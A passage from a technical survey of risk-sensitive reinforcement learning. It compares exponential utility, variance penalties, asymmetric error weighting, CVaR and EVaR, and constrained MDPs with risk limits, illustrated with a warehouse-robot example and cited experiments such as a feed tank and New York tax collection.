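The right-hand side is an ordinary average, so every observed step provides a sample of it. The agent can move its entry towards the sample as in Q-learning:

W(s, a) ← W(s, a) + α [ exp(βr) min W(s′, a′) / W₀ − W(s, a) ]

W₀ is the current entry for one fixed state and action. Dividing by it keeps the products from growing or shrinking without limit in a task that never ends. *A Learning Algorithm for Risk-Sensitive Cost* (Basu et al., 2008) extends this work by replacing the table with a weighted sum of features, and also covers continuous states.

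Gosavi, Das and Murray argue in *Beyond Exponential Utility Functions* that the exponentials can make the learned values so large that the computer overflows, and that this happens in the highly variable problems for which people want risk aversion. A standard double-precision number overflows at about e⁷¹⁰, so with β = 1 a single reward of 900 causes an overflow. With β = −1 the same reward gives e⁻⁹⁰⁰, which the computer rounds to zero. The objection applies to methods that store the exponentials themselves, as the update for W does.

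### The same criterion as protection against a wrong model

Exponential utility concerns inherent uncertainty, since it assumes that the probabilities are known. But Osogami (2012) proved that it is equivalent to a kind of robust MDP, and García and Fernández credit Moldovan and Abbeel with the same result in another 2012 paper. For a negative β and estimated probabilities p,

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)] = min over q of [ expected return under q + (1/|β|) D(q, p) ]

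The minimum is over all alternative probabilities q, and D is the relative entropy, which measures how far q departs from p. An imaginary opponent can choose worse probabilities than the estimated ones, but its penalty grows as it moves further from the estimates.

On the fast route at β = −0.5, the opponent's best choice is to raise the chance of a fall from 1% to 80%. This cuts the expected return to 2.36, but the penalty for the change adds 6.41, so the total is again 8.77. At β = −0.1, the penalty for the same change is larger, so the opponent raises the chance only to 3.2%. In Nilim and El Ghaoui's version of robust planning, the designer sets a fixed boundary around the plausible models, whereas exponential utility replaces the boundary with a penalty that grows with distance from the original model.

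This gives a second reason to use the criterion, because one parameter protects against both bad luck and modest errors in the model. A 2022 paper also titled *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* similarly reports analytical results in which exponential criteria make a learner more robust to changes in the model and the environment. However, the protection doesn't extend to hazards the model omits. If p gives an event zero probability, D is infinite for any q that allows the event, so the opponent can never choose such a q. A robot that has never fallen, and so estimates the risk of falling as zero, values the fast route at 12 for every β.

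### Subtracting the variance directly

If variance is what the agent wants to avoid, the designer can put it into the objective without the exponential:

E[R] − k Var(R)

Markowitz (1952) introduced this criterion for financial portfolios. The weight k sets how heavily variance is penalized. When returns are Gaussian, the criterion with k = |β|/2 exactly equals exponential utility, because the later terms of the expansion are all zero. García and Fernández report that Sato and colleagues (2002) optimized a combination of mean and variance directly by assuming Gaussian returns, but object that this assumption fails in most situations. The returns of the three warehouse routes are not Gaussian either.

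The right value of k also depends on the units, since switching from dollars to cents multiplies the mean by 100 and the variance by 10,000. Gosavi and colleagues compare a gamble that pays $900 with probability 0.9 and $100 otherwise with one that pays $900 with probability 0.8 and $500 otherwise. Both have a mean of $820, but the first has a variance of 57,600 and the second 25,600 (the paper prints 37,120, apparently by mistake). Any positive k favors the second gamble. At their suggested weight of 0.2, though, the penalties are 11,520 and 5,120, so a sure payment of nothing would score higher than either gamble.

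Penalizing variance can make it worthwhile to waste reward. Suppose a robot earns either 0 or 10 with equal chance and can then throw some of it away. With k = 0.2, keeping everything scores 5 − 0.2 × 25 = 0. If the robot discards half whenever it earns 10, its outcomes are 0 and 5, and it scores 2.5 − 0.2 × 6.25 = 1.25. García and Fernández mention that Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) found counterintuitive policies under this criterion. Discarding reward in this way never raises exponential utility, since raising the return of any run raises the utility.

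The same example shows why dynamic programming fails. A robot that has just earned 10 has a reason to discard some of it only because it might have earned 0. If it considers only what can happen from its present state, it has no reason to do so. The best later action therefore depends on runs that didn't happen, so the agent cannot solve the problem by working backwards one state at a time.

Evaluating the variance of a fixed policy's return is much easier. The variance from a state is the variance of the next states' expected returns plus the average of their variances. If a robot moves with equal chance to a state with mean 10 and variance 0 or to one with mean 0 and variance 4, the first part is 25 and the second is 2, for a total of 27. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013) used this kind of relation in *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*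 to learn the variance from experience, approximating it with a weighted sum of features. They proved that their methods converge and tested them on a problem with a four-dimensional continuous state.

### How hard is the best trade-off?

Finding the policy with the best trade-off is hard even when the agent knows every transition probability. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2012) summarizes Mannor and Tsitsiklis's result that maximizing the mean under a cap on the variance is as hard as the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. No known method solves every large instance of that problem efficiently. For some variance criteria, even finding an approximate solution is intractable.

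Tamar and colleagues use a small MDP to illustrate one source of the difficulty. The agent makes two choices, each worth +1 or −1. Without randomizing, it can get a total of −2, 0 or 2 with no variance. Any other average requires a random policy. An average of 1, for example, has a variance of at least 1.

This can trap a learner that changes its policy gradually. Suppose the cap on the variance is 0.5 and the learner starts with +1 followed by −1. The best policy is to choose +1 twice, which has no variance, but every gradual path to it passes through policies that exceed the cap. If the learner obeys the cap, it gets stuck at an average return of about 0.29.

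Tamar and colleagues accept this limitation and look only for a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve. Their method is a policy gradient. The policy is a formula with adjustable numbers θ, and after each run the agent shifts them so that the actions of good runs become more likely. To account for variance, the agent keeps running estimates of the mean, J, and the variance, V:

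J ← J + α(R − J)

V ← V + α(R² − J² − V)

It then updates the policy, with c as the cap on the variance:

θ ← θ + η [ R − 2λ max(0, V − c)(R² − 2JR) ] z

Here z is the direction that makes the actions just taken more likely, η is a small step size and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The printed update has 2J instead of 2JR, which contradicts the gradient formula just before it.) While the variance is below the cap, the second term is zero and the agent is trained only to increase reward. Once the variance exceeds the cap, the penalty applies, and it grows with the squared distance between a run's return and the average return, since R² − 2JR equals (R − J)² − J².

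The estimates J and V must change faster than the policy, so that they stay close to the current policy's true mean and variance. Under this condition, Tamar and colleagues prove convergence to a local optimum of the penalized objective. The proof also assumes that the MDP is ergodic under every policy, so it does not apply to a robot that can destroy itself.

They tested the method on an investment problem. The investor can hold a safe asset, which has a fixed interest rate and can be sold at any time, or a second asset whose interest rate switches between a high and a low value. The second asset is locked up for a fixed period and may default. At each step, the investor decides whether to put a fixed fraction of the total cash into the second asset. Maximizing the average reward led to a risky policy with high gains. Capping the variance at 20 reduced both the risk and the gains.

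The third policy maximized the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean divided by the standard deviation. It almost never bought the second asset, probably because the ratio involves dividing by a number close to zero. Among the warehouse routes, the ratio is 1 for the variable route, about 10 for the fast route and infinite for the steady one. It would still be infinite if the steady route gave only 0.01. Tamar and colleagues suggest that other measures of risk might be more prudent. García and Fernández repeat the warning, but they also copy an error from the experiment's description, which gives the Sharpe ratio as the mean multiplied by the standard deviation.

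Gosavi and colleagues penalize the variance of individual rewards instead of the variance of the whole return, which gives a simpler, Q-learning style update. At each step, their agent subtracts a multiple of the squared difference between the reward and its long-run average. The two variances can differ greatly. A policy that alternates between earning +1 and −1 has a reward variance of 1, and so does a policy that earns +1 or −1 by coin toss. After ten steps, the total is always 0 under the alternating policy but has a variance of 10 under the coin-toss policy. The per-step penalty is therefore better suited to a manager who wants steady monthly figures than to one who worries about the total.

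Penalizing variance also penalizes unusually high returns. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) shows this with a choice among three actions, A1, A2 and A3. A risk-neutral policy chose A2, which has the highest mean. A3 has a mean of 3 and infinite variance, which comes from occasional very high returns. A policy penalized only for shortfalls below the mean chose A3 because of its smaller downside, while a policy penalized for standard deviation chose A1.

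### Giving bad surprises more weight

Mihatsch and Neuneier avoided both the exponential and the variance by changing how the agent learns from each step. The gap between the new evidence and the old estimate in the Q-learning update is called the temporal-difference error:

d = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

A negative d means that things went worse than expected. Their risk-sensitive version multiplies positive errors by 1 − κ and negative errors by 1 + κ, where κ lies between −1 and 1:

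Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(1 − κ)d if d is positive

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(1 + κ)d if d is negative

With κ = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. A positive κ makes the agent risk-averse, and in the limit κ → 1 it becomes a minimax agent.

An entry settles when the weighted errors balance. On the fast route, the error is 12 − Q after a successful crossing and −Q after a fall, so

0.99(1 − κ)(12 − Q) = 0.01(1 + κ)Q

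Solving for Q gives

Q = 12 × 0.99(1 − κ) / [ 0.99(1 − κ) + 0.01(1 + κ) ]

The robot still takes the fast route at κ = 0.9, where that route is worth 10.07, but switches to the steady route at about κ = 0.96. By κ = 0.97 the fast route is worth 7.21. The variable route is worth 10(1 − κ), so it drops below the steady route once κ passes 0.2. At a moderate value such as κ = 0.5, the robot would therefore avoid the blocked corridor but still cross the ledge.

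The weighting has the same effect as changing the odds. At κ = 0.9, a negative error counts 19 times as much as a positive one of the same size, so the robot values the ledge as if the chance of a fall were 16%. Shen and colleagues (2014), in another article titled *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, generalized this by applying a utility function to the error. They point out that this in effect transforms the transition probabilities as well as the rewards. With a suitable utility function, their agents reproduce features of human behavior, such as different attitudes to risk for gains and losses.

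Weighting the errors has two practical advantages over exponential utility. The same κ applies at every step, so discounting doesn't make the policy depend on time, and an ordinary value table is enough. The units of reward don't matter either, since multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every value by ten and leaves the policy unchanged.

Neuneier and Mihatsch state that the method has a unique solution for every κ strictly between −1 and 1, and that learning with a table converges to it with probability 1. They also bound the average return the agent gives up, with a bound that grows with κ and with the gap between the best expected return and the best worst-case return. García and Fernández add that the longer 2002 article shows that the method has the same limiting behavior as exponential utility.

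Learning becomes slower as κ approaches 1. When the agent knows the transition probabilities and updates the whole table at once, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most

1 − α(1 − |κ|)(1 − γ)

With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, this guarantees that the error halves within 14 sweeps at κ = 0. At κ = 0.97, where the robot finally avoids the ledge, the bound rises to 462 sweeps. Neuneier and Mihatsch suggest larger steps as a partial remedy.

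They tested the method on an artificial stock whose price tends to rise but is more likely to drop suddenly the higher it goes. At each step the investor holds either the stock or cash, which earns nothing, and pays to switch between them. The agent learned from 2,000 price points. At κ = 0.3 it became slightly more reluctant to buy, and at κ = 0.8 it was also quicker to sell stock it already held. At κ = 0.9 it held the stock in only five of the situations in its table. The worst-case investor never bought the stock, because the price could always fall.

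They then simulated 10,000 runs from a starting point at which a drop was likely, using the policies for κ = 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The higher values reduced the losses and left the gains almost unchanged. A variance penalty doesn't distinguish between losses and gains in this way, although the evidence comes from one invented market with a single stock. The learning also carried no risk, because Neuneier and Mihatsch assume that the investor's decisions don't affect prices. The agent can therefore replay old prices and work out what any investment would have earned, whereas a robot on a ledge has no record of what would have happened if it had acted differently.

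### The average of the worst few percent

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) directly measures the worst part of the return distribution. At the 5% level, it is the mean return over the worst 5% of runs. On the fast route, those are the 1% of runs that end in a fall and return 0, plus another 4% that return 12, so the CVaR is (1 × 0 + 4 × 12)/5 = 9.6. The steady route has a CVaR of 8 and the variable route has a CVaR of 0. The robot still takes the fast route at this level, but switches to the steady route at levels below 3%.

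Unlike value-at-risk, CVaR depends on how bad the rare outcomes are. If a fall gave a return of −1,000 instead of 0, the fast route's CVaR would drop to about −190. CVaR also doesn't penalize unusually high returns.

The simplest way to learn CVaR is to learn the whole distribution of returns, from which the agent can also calculate many other risk measures. García and Fernández describe an algorithm by Morimura and colleagues (2010) that estimates this distribution for use in a version of Sarsa. But according to their survey, the CVaR version had proved effective only in a very simple MDP with 14 states.

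Planning with CVaR is difficult because the worst runs of the whole task aren't necessarily the worst runs from each state. Suppose the level is 2%. If a robot only has to choose a route, it values the ledge at 6 and takes the steady route. Now suppose the robot first earns either 0 or 100 with equal chance. All of the worst runs begin with 0, so the worst 2% overall are the worst 4% of the runs that begin that way. At 4%, the ledge is worth 9, which is more than the steady route. The best plan for the whole task therefore sends a robot that earned 0 over the ledge, although a robot that started at the same spot with the same 2% criterion would take the steady route.

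Dynamic programming can still solve the problem if the agent also keeps track of what it has earned. CVaR at level p has an equivalent form:

CVaR = max over y of [ y − E[max(0, y − R)] / p ]

For the fast route at 5%, the best y is 12, and the formula gives 12 − 0.01 × 12/0.05 = 9.6. With y fixed, the agent only has to minimize its average shortfall below y. This is an ordinary expected cost that depends on the final total, so without discounting, a table indexed by the current state and the total so far is enough. The agent solves the problem for each candidate y and keeps the best answer. Neuneier and Mihatsch mention adding past returns to the state as a general remedy for criteria of this kind, but object that this makes the problem larger. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Hau and colleagues, 2025) cites recent model-free methods for CVaR and value-at-risk, and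 notes that the best policy may depend on the history.

### Model-free learning with exponential utility

Su and colleagues also present a Q-learning algorithm for exponential utility itself. Like Borkar, they drop the discount factor, so β stays constant, but they consider tasks that end instead of tasks that run forever. If a negative β means risk aversion (they use the opposite sign), their update is

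Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ 1 − exp(βd) ]

Here d is the temporal-difference error without discounting. At β = −0.5, an error of +4 contributes 0.86 and an error of −4 contributes −6.39, so the negative error counts about seven times as much as the positive one. The weight depends on the size of the error, whereas in Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule it depends only on the sign. An entry converges when the average of exp(βd) is 1, and it then equals the exponential utility exactly, which is 8.77 on the fast route. Overflow is less of a problem because the rule takes the exponential of the error instead of the whole return.

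The old complaint that exponential utility has no model-free algorithm is therefore out of date. The complaint about time-dependent policies still holds for discounted returns, since Borkar, like Su and colleagues, avoids the problem by not discounting.

Without a discount factor, a strongly risk-averse agent may value a policy at minus infinity even though its expected return is finite. Suppose a robot is stuck in a loop with a reward of −1 per step and a 90% chance of staying in it after each step. The expected return is −10. But the probability of a long delay shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, while the weight on it grows by a factor of e^|β|. If |β| is more than about 0.105, the weight grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the weighted average is infinite and the policy's value is minus infinity. Su and colleagues therefore assume that every policy eventually ends the task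 and require a sufficiently small |β|. Their algorithm also checks whether the errors stay within set limits, and gives an entry the value minus infinity if they don't. Limits that are too narrow can spoil a good solution, while wide ones make the algorithm slower to detect a real divergence.

They use the same rule to optimize entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which, like CVaR, is set at a percentage level. The agent learns a policy for each of several values of β, subtracts a penalty that depends on β and the level, and keeps the policy with the highest result. Su and colleagues recommend EVaR as a close approximation to CVaR, but it can be far more cautious when losses are rare and large. At the 5% level, the fast route has a CVaR of 9.6 but an EVaR of only about 2.8, so the warehouse robot would take a different route under each measure.

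In tests on a cliff world and a gambling problem, the learned EVaR values came close to the exact ones after about 20,000 samples. Policies for two risk levels were also compared on the cliff world over 48,000 simulated runs. The more cautious policy, at the 20% level, had returns between 0 and 2 with a mean of 1.92, while the policy at the 60% level had a mean of −0.074. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that both policies were optimal. EVaR is never above the mean or below the worst outcome, so the cautious policy would have been better at the 60% level too. Either the learner had not found the best policy for that level or the paper reports a wrong figure.

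The convergence proof applies only when values are stored in a table. Su and colleagues expect the rule to work with neural networks, but leave the theory for that case open. The proof also keeps Watkins and Dayan's condition that every action, including the harmful ones, is tried an unlimited number of times.

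## Limiting the probability of entering a dangerous state

Every criterion so far judges a policy by its returns alone, so a crash matters only if it lowers the average return, widens the spread or worsens the worst case. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, set a separate limit on the probability of entering a dangerous state. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. The return is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to represent the harm of an explosion as lost yield, for instance when lives are at stake.

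Geibel and Wysotzki let the designer set a threshold, ω, and look for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose probability of disaster is at most ω. They object that with a large negative reward for an explosion, the agent would generally avoid explosions, but the designer still wouldn't know how likely one was. A plant's operator may also find it easier to name an acceptable probability of an explosion than to decide how many tons of product one is worth. They don't try to make the risk as small as possible, because the agent could do that by never starting the plant.

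### Risk as a second value function

The designer begins by listing the error states, which the agent must not enter and which end the run. For the warehouse robot, lying wrecked below the ledge is an error state, but standing in front of a blocked corridor is not, although both earn 0. The risk of a policy from state s is

ρ(s) = probability that a run starting in s ends in an error state

To let an agent learn this probability, Geibel and Wysotzki add a second signal, a cost of 1 for entering an error state and 0 otherwise. An error state ends the run, so the total cost is either 1 or 0, and its average is the probability of entering an error state. For example, if a path has three moves, each with a 1% chance of a fall, the expected cost is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.99² × 0.01 = 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.0297, which is the probability of falling somewhere on the path.

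The cost has to be undiscounted for this to work. At γ = 0.9, the same path would have an expected cost of 0.0268, which is not the probability of entering a dangerous state. The error is serious over longer runs, where a crash that is certain to happen in twenty steps would count as a risk of only 12%.

Since risk is an expected total, the agent can learn it in the same way as a Q-value. It keeps a second table, Q̄(s, a), for the risk of taking action a in state s and following its policy afterwards. Rewards don't affect this table. Suppose an entry is 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.5. If the action leads to a state with an estimated risk of 0.3, the entry moves halfway, to 0.2. If it leads to an error state, the entry rises to 0.1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.55.

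*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) later used the same definition, with error states that may involve harm to the agent, the learning system or anything outside it. Fulkerson, Littman and Keim had sketched a similar approach in 1998, but they set a minimum probability of reaching a goal. The two constraints are equivalent when every run ends in either a goal or an error state. However, a robot that wanders forever without entering an error state satisfies the limit on risk but never reaches its goal.

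### The constrained MDP

Maximizing one expected total while keeping others within limits is a constrained MDP. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. In the usual notation, which Gu, Yang and colleagues, in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take from Altman, the problem is

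maximize E[R] subject to E[Cᵢ] ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, m

Here Cᵢ is the total of the i-th cost over a run, and bᵢ is its limit. The error-state case has one cost, with limit ω.

A limit on average cost can permit some very bad runs. Suppose a robot uses no emergency power in nine runs out of ten and 100 units in the tenth. Its average is 10, so it meets a limit of 10. Gu and colleagues also list probabilistic constraints, which require the total cost to stay within its limit in at least a given share of runs. A requirement of 95% would rule this robot out, since it stays within the limit in only 90% of runs. With error states, the two kinds of constraint are the same, because a run's cost is 1 if it enters an error state and 0 otherwise, which makes the average cost equal to the probability of entering one.

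### Solving it with a linear program

When the agent knows the transition probabilities, it can solve a constrained MDP exactly. The trick is to choose how often the agent takes each action, rather than choosing a policy directly. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times in a run that the agent takes action a in state s. These numbers together are the occupation measure. For a task that always ends, with no discounting, the problem becomes:

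maximize Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to

1. Σ x(s, a) over actions a = μ(s) + Σ p(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) over all s′ and a′, for every state s where the run continues

2. Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ ω

3. x(s, a) ≥ 0

The objective is the expected return, since each use of an action contributes its average reward. Constraint 1 makes the numbers consistent with the environment. Its left side counts departures from state s, and its right side counts arrivals, either because the run starts there (with probability μ(s)) or because an earlier action led there. For example, suppose each run starts on a wet square and the robot's attempt to leave fails one time in ten. The expected number of attempts, x, must satisfy x = 1 + 0.1x, so x is about 1.11. Without this constraint, the objective could include a reward a thousand times for a place the robot rarely reaches.

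Constraint 2 is the safety limit. In it, c(s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads directly to an error state, so the sum is the total risk of the run. Constraint 3 rules out negative visit counts. Once the agent has the best x, its policy is to take action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s.

The objective and all the constraints are linear in x, so standard software can solve large instances quickly. Variance is not linear in x, which is one reason the previous section's cap on variance makes problems so hard to solve. *Expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* proves that the linear program has the same optimal value as the original problem, even when runs need not end and costs may be negative. It also shows that the agent can do equally well with policies that randomize based only on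 the present state.

The three routes make a very small linear program. There is one decision, so the x values are the probabilities of taking each route. The robot maximizes

8 x(steady) + 10 x(variable) + 11.88 x(fast)

while the probabilities add up to 1 and the risk, 0.01 x(fast), is at most ω. With ω = 0.005, the robot may take the ledge on at most half its trips. The variable route is the better use of the other half, so the best policy mixes the two equally and has a mean return of 0.5 × 11.88 + 0.5 × 10 = 10.94.

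Only a randomized policy can use the whole allowance. The best policy that always takes the same route is the variable one, which gives 10. Larger problems need very little randomizing. Geibel and Wysotzki cite Feinberg and Shwartz's result that, with one constraint, a fixed starting state and equal discount factors, some optimal policy randomizes in at most one state, and only between two actions there.

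### A limit or a penalty?

The Lagrangian form of the problem connects limits to penalties. It replaces the constraint with a price λ for each unit of risk above ω:

L = E[R] − λ(ρ − ω)

For a fixed λ, maximizing L means solving an ordinary MDP in which each disaster subtracts λ from the return. The designer then chooses the λ that minimizes this maximum. In the warehouse, L is 11.88 − 0.005λ for the fast route and 10 + 0.005λ for the variable route. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at λ = 188, which gives 10.94, the same value as the linear program. Altman proved in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that the two approaches have the same optimal value under suitable conditions.

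Although the prices agree, the policies may not. The table compares fixed penalties with the limit.

| Rule | Route chosen | Mean return before any penalty | Chance of losing the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 100 | Fast | 11.88 | 1% |
| Penalty of 188 | Fast, variable or any mixture | 10 to 11.88 | 0 to 1% |
| Penalty of 300 | Variable | 10 | 0 |
| Limit of ω = 0.005 | Fast and variable, half each | 10.94 | 0.5% |

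No penalty makes the half-and-half mixture better than both routes. As in the first section, the robot abandons the ledge entirely once the penalty passes 188. At exactly 188, the mixture and the two routes are equally good.

A limit on risk also implies a penalty, but that penalty depends on the alternatives. Near ω = 0.005, raising the limit by 0.001 raises the best mean return by 0.188, so the designer in effect values the robot at 188. Suppose the corridor starts to be blocked so often that the variable route's mean return drops from 10 to 6. With a fixed penalty of 200, the robot previously avoided the ledge, because the fast route's return after the penalty, 11.88 − 2 = 9.88, was less than 10. Now the best alternative is the steady route at 8, so the robot crosses the ledge on every trip and its risk rises from zero to 1%. With the limit, it mixes the fast and steady routes and its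 risk stays at 0.5%. The implied penalty rises to 388 without anyone resetting it.

The limit has the opposite weakness, because it allows the same risk however small the gain. If the fast route were better than the variable one by only 0.01 on average, the robot would still use its full allowance and cross the ledge half the time, taking a 0.5% chance of destruction for an average gain of 0.005. Any penalty above 1 would prevent this. A limit makes most sense when someone has a good reason for a particular level of risk, while a penalty makes most sense when the loss can be valued in the same units as the reward. A designer can also use both.

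The risk allowed on each run also accumulates over repeated runs. A robot that uses its full 0.5% allowance on every run has a 39% chance of being lost within a hundred runs. An owner who cares about the robot's survival over a year therefore has to set ω based on the number of runs in that year.

### Raising the weight on return

The linear program needs the transition probabilities, which a learning agent doesn't have. Geibel and Wysotzki instead give a method that learns from experience. It keeps the two tables Q and Q̄ and chooses actions by a weighted combination of them:

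Q_ξ(s, a) = ξ Q(s, a) − Q̄(s, a)

The weight ξ sets how much return matters compared with risk. After each step the agent finds a*, the action with the highest Q_ξ in the new state s′, and updates both tables as if it will take that action next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a*) − Q(s, a) ]

Q̄(s, a) ← Q̄(s, a) + α [ c + Q̄(s′, a*) − Q̄(s, a) ]

The designer chooses the risk limit ω, and the agent finds ξ by raising it gradually from 0. At ξ = 0, the agent ignores return except to break ties and learns the policy with the lowest risk. If even this policy exceeds ω, the limit may be unattainable. Otherwise the agent raises ξ a little, continues learning from the existing tables until its policy settles, and checks the risk again. It stops when the risk in one of the designer's selected states exceeds ω, and keeps the last policy that met the limit.

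In the warehouse, the steady and variable routes both have zero risk, so at ξ = 0 the robot takes the variable route on the tie-break. The fast route becomes better when 11.88ξ − 0.01 exceeds 10ξ, at ξ ≈ 0.0053. The robot then switches to it completely, raising the risk from 0 to 1%, and the search stops. The robot is left with the variable route, whose mean of 10 is 0.94 lower than the mixture's. Geibel and Wysotzki consider only policies without randomness, for efficiency and to keep the agent predictable.

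The switching weight is 1/188 because a weight of ξ gives the same policies as adding a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state, provided the two tables have the same discount factor. The method therefore searches for the right penalty, starting from an infinite one. It still avoids the problems with setting a penalty by hand, because the designer doesn't have to guess the figure and can read the resulting risk from the second table.

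Discounting reward and risk at different rates can make the agent's preferences change as it moves. If γ is 0.9 and the risk is undiscounted, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third of its value, while a crash ten steps ahead counts in full. When the agent gets there, it also counts the reward in full, and may prefer an action that looked too dangerous ten steps earlier. There may therefore be no fixed policy that is best at every stage, and learning can oscillate. To prevent this, Geibel and Wysotzki suggest discounting the risk during learning and using the undiscounted risk to decide when to stop raising ξ.

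### The grid world

They first tested the method on a grid of 36 squares. The eleven squares along the left and bottom edges are error states. One goal is in the corner next to these edges, and the other is in the far corner. Each move has a 0.21 probability of going in one of the three wrong directions. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9 and ω = 0.13. Entering an error state carries no penalty, but it ends the run without a reward.

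The lowest-risk policy keeps the risk below ω from every square that is not an error state, and has an average value of 0.442. The policy with the highest return has a value of 0.46, but its risk exceeds ω from two squares. From one of these, three squares to the right of the near goal, the agent walks to the goal along the edge, where every move may slip into an error state. The method raised ξ step by step and stopped at 0.64 with a policy between the two. Under this policy, the agent moves up from the same square, away from the edge. Discounting the risk during learning led to the same policy.

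The difference between 0.442 and 0.46 means that caution reduces the return by at most about 4% in this grid. The chosen policy may not have met the limit, however. From the square two to the right of the near goal, it still sends the agent left along the edge. If the three wrong directions are equally likely, each move there has a 7% chance of ending in an error state, and the total risk from that square is about 15%. Either the slips were not evenly divided or the learned estimates of risk were too low.

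### The feed tank

The second test is closer to the chemical plant. A tank feeds a distillation column, which works best at a constant outflow of 0.8. The inflow is random, and over 16 time steps its mean drops from 1.8 to 0.2 before rising to 1.2. At each step, the agent chooses one of 21 outflows between 0.55 and 1.05 and is penalized by the squared difference from 0.8. The tank's level starts at 0.4, and any level outside the range 0.25 to 0.75 is an error state.

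The two aims conflict. With an outflow of exactly 0.8 and average inflows, the level rises to 0.74 after four steps, just below the upper limit. Under the inflow distribution that Geibel and Wysotzki give, the level would be above the limit at that point in about 30% of runs. To lower this risk, the agent has to let out more than the column needs while the inflow is high.

They compared their results with those of Li and colleagues (2002), who solved the same problem by mathematical programming. That method fixes all 16 outflows in advance and relies on Gaussian inflows and linear dynamics. One learner also fixed its outflows in advance, and another could adjust them in response to the tank's level. The table gives the average total squared deviation from 0.8, so lower is better.

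| Method | ω = 0.2 | ω = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, fixed outflows | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learner, fixed outflows | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learner, responding to the level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The learner that observed the tank level did best at both limits, but a controller that can react has an advantage over a fixed schedule. Given the same information as Li and colleagues' method, the learner was slightly better at ω = 0.2 and clearly worse at ω = 0.1, so the comparison mostly shows the benefit of observing the tank. The case for learning is that it requires neither Gaussian inflows nor linear equations. A harder version of the problem also limited the concentrations of two substances, whose inflow concentrations followed a distribution with two peaks. The lowest risk the learner achieved there was 6.2%, so it would not have met a 5% limit.

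Geibel and Wysotzki also tried Mihatsch and Neuneier's method, which gives bad surprises more weight, on the tank. Whatever the value of κ, the agent kept the outflow at 0.8 throughout. This policy's return is exactly 0, the best possible, on every run, so its variance is zero and its worst case is optimal. The return doesn't reflect the risk of the tank overflowing or running low. Similarly, in the grid world, a policy that heads for the nearest error state nearly always gets a return of 0, so its returns are very consistent.

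This is good evidence that low variance doesn't imply safety, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The designers left the overflow out of the reward, so no method that uses only rewards could have learned to avoid it. With a penalty for leaving the permitted range, a higher κ would probably have made the agent more careful. But someone would have had to choose the penalty, which Geibel and Wysotzki wanted to avoid.

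They acknowledge that their guarantees are modest. For a fixed ξ, learning with a table converges when neither criterion uses discounting, provided that runs end or that policies under which they never end have infinite cost. With discounted returns and undiscounted risk, they only conjecture convergence, and only for tasks in which no state can recur. The search over ξ may miss the best policy, as it does in the warehouse. For the tank, neural networks replaced the tables, so learning might not converge. The estimated risk and value fluctuated as ξ rose, and they picked the best policy below the risk limit instead of the one with the largest ξ.

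A designer can estimate the finished policy's risk by running it many times, and the paper used 1,000 test runs. But the risk limit ω applies only to the finished policy, not to the learning process, in which the agent has to enter error states to find out how likely they are.

### Collecting taxes in New York

One of the larger early uses of constrained reinforcement learning was in tax collection, which involves no physical danger. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville et al., 2010) describes a system that New York State used to decide how to pursue unpaid taxes. Each state of the MDP describes a taxpayer's situation with about 200 features, and the actions include letters, phone calls, warrants and levies. (A levy takes money from a bank account or another third party, and can only follow a warrant.) The reward is the money collected.

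Some limits concern staff. For example, the call center had 225 hours a day, enough for about 1,600 phone calls at an estimated 0.14 hours each. Other limits come from about 300 legal and business rules, which remove particular actions for particular taxpayers. These rules are per-state constraints, since good behavior in other states cannot make an illegal levy acceptable.

The standard constrained MDP limits a total over a whole run. Abe and colleagues instead assumed that the mix of taxpayers stays roughly stable, so that the available staff hours set a fixed limit at each round of learning. Ordinary Q-learning picks the best next action for each state separately. Their version instead uses a linear program to find the best allocation of actions across all taxpayers within the staff limits. If the call center is full, a taxpayer for whom a call would be best may get a letter instead. Looking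 several steps ahead matters because a warrant brings in little money by itself but makes a later levy possible.

The system went into operation in December 2009. In *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State*, Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues (2012) report that collections rose by $83 million, or 8.22%, from 2009 to 2010, compared with a usual increase of 2% to 4%, while warrants fell by 9% and levies by 3%. They attribute $40–50 million of the increase to the system. They compare one year with the next, without a control group, and they work for the tax department and for IBM, which built the system. However, they note that 2009 had been an unusually good year and that staff numbers fell in 2010, both of which make the increase harder to attribute to other causes.

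The system did not have to explore, because it learned from records of past cases covering a few hundred thousand taxpayers. The limits were also known in advance. A robot near a ledge has neither advantage, since it must learn the consequences of an action by taking it.

### Keeping to the limit while learning

Recent theory in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) addresses that gap. Its central requirement is that an agent stay safe in every episode (every run) while it learns, even if it performs poorly. Whether this is possible depends on what the agent knows at the start.

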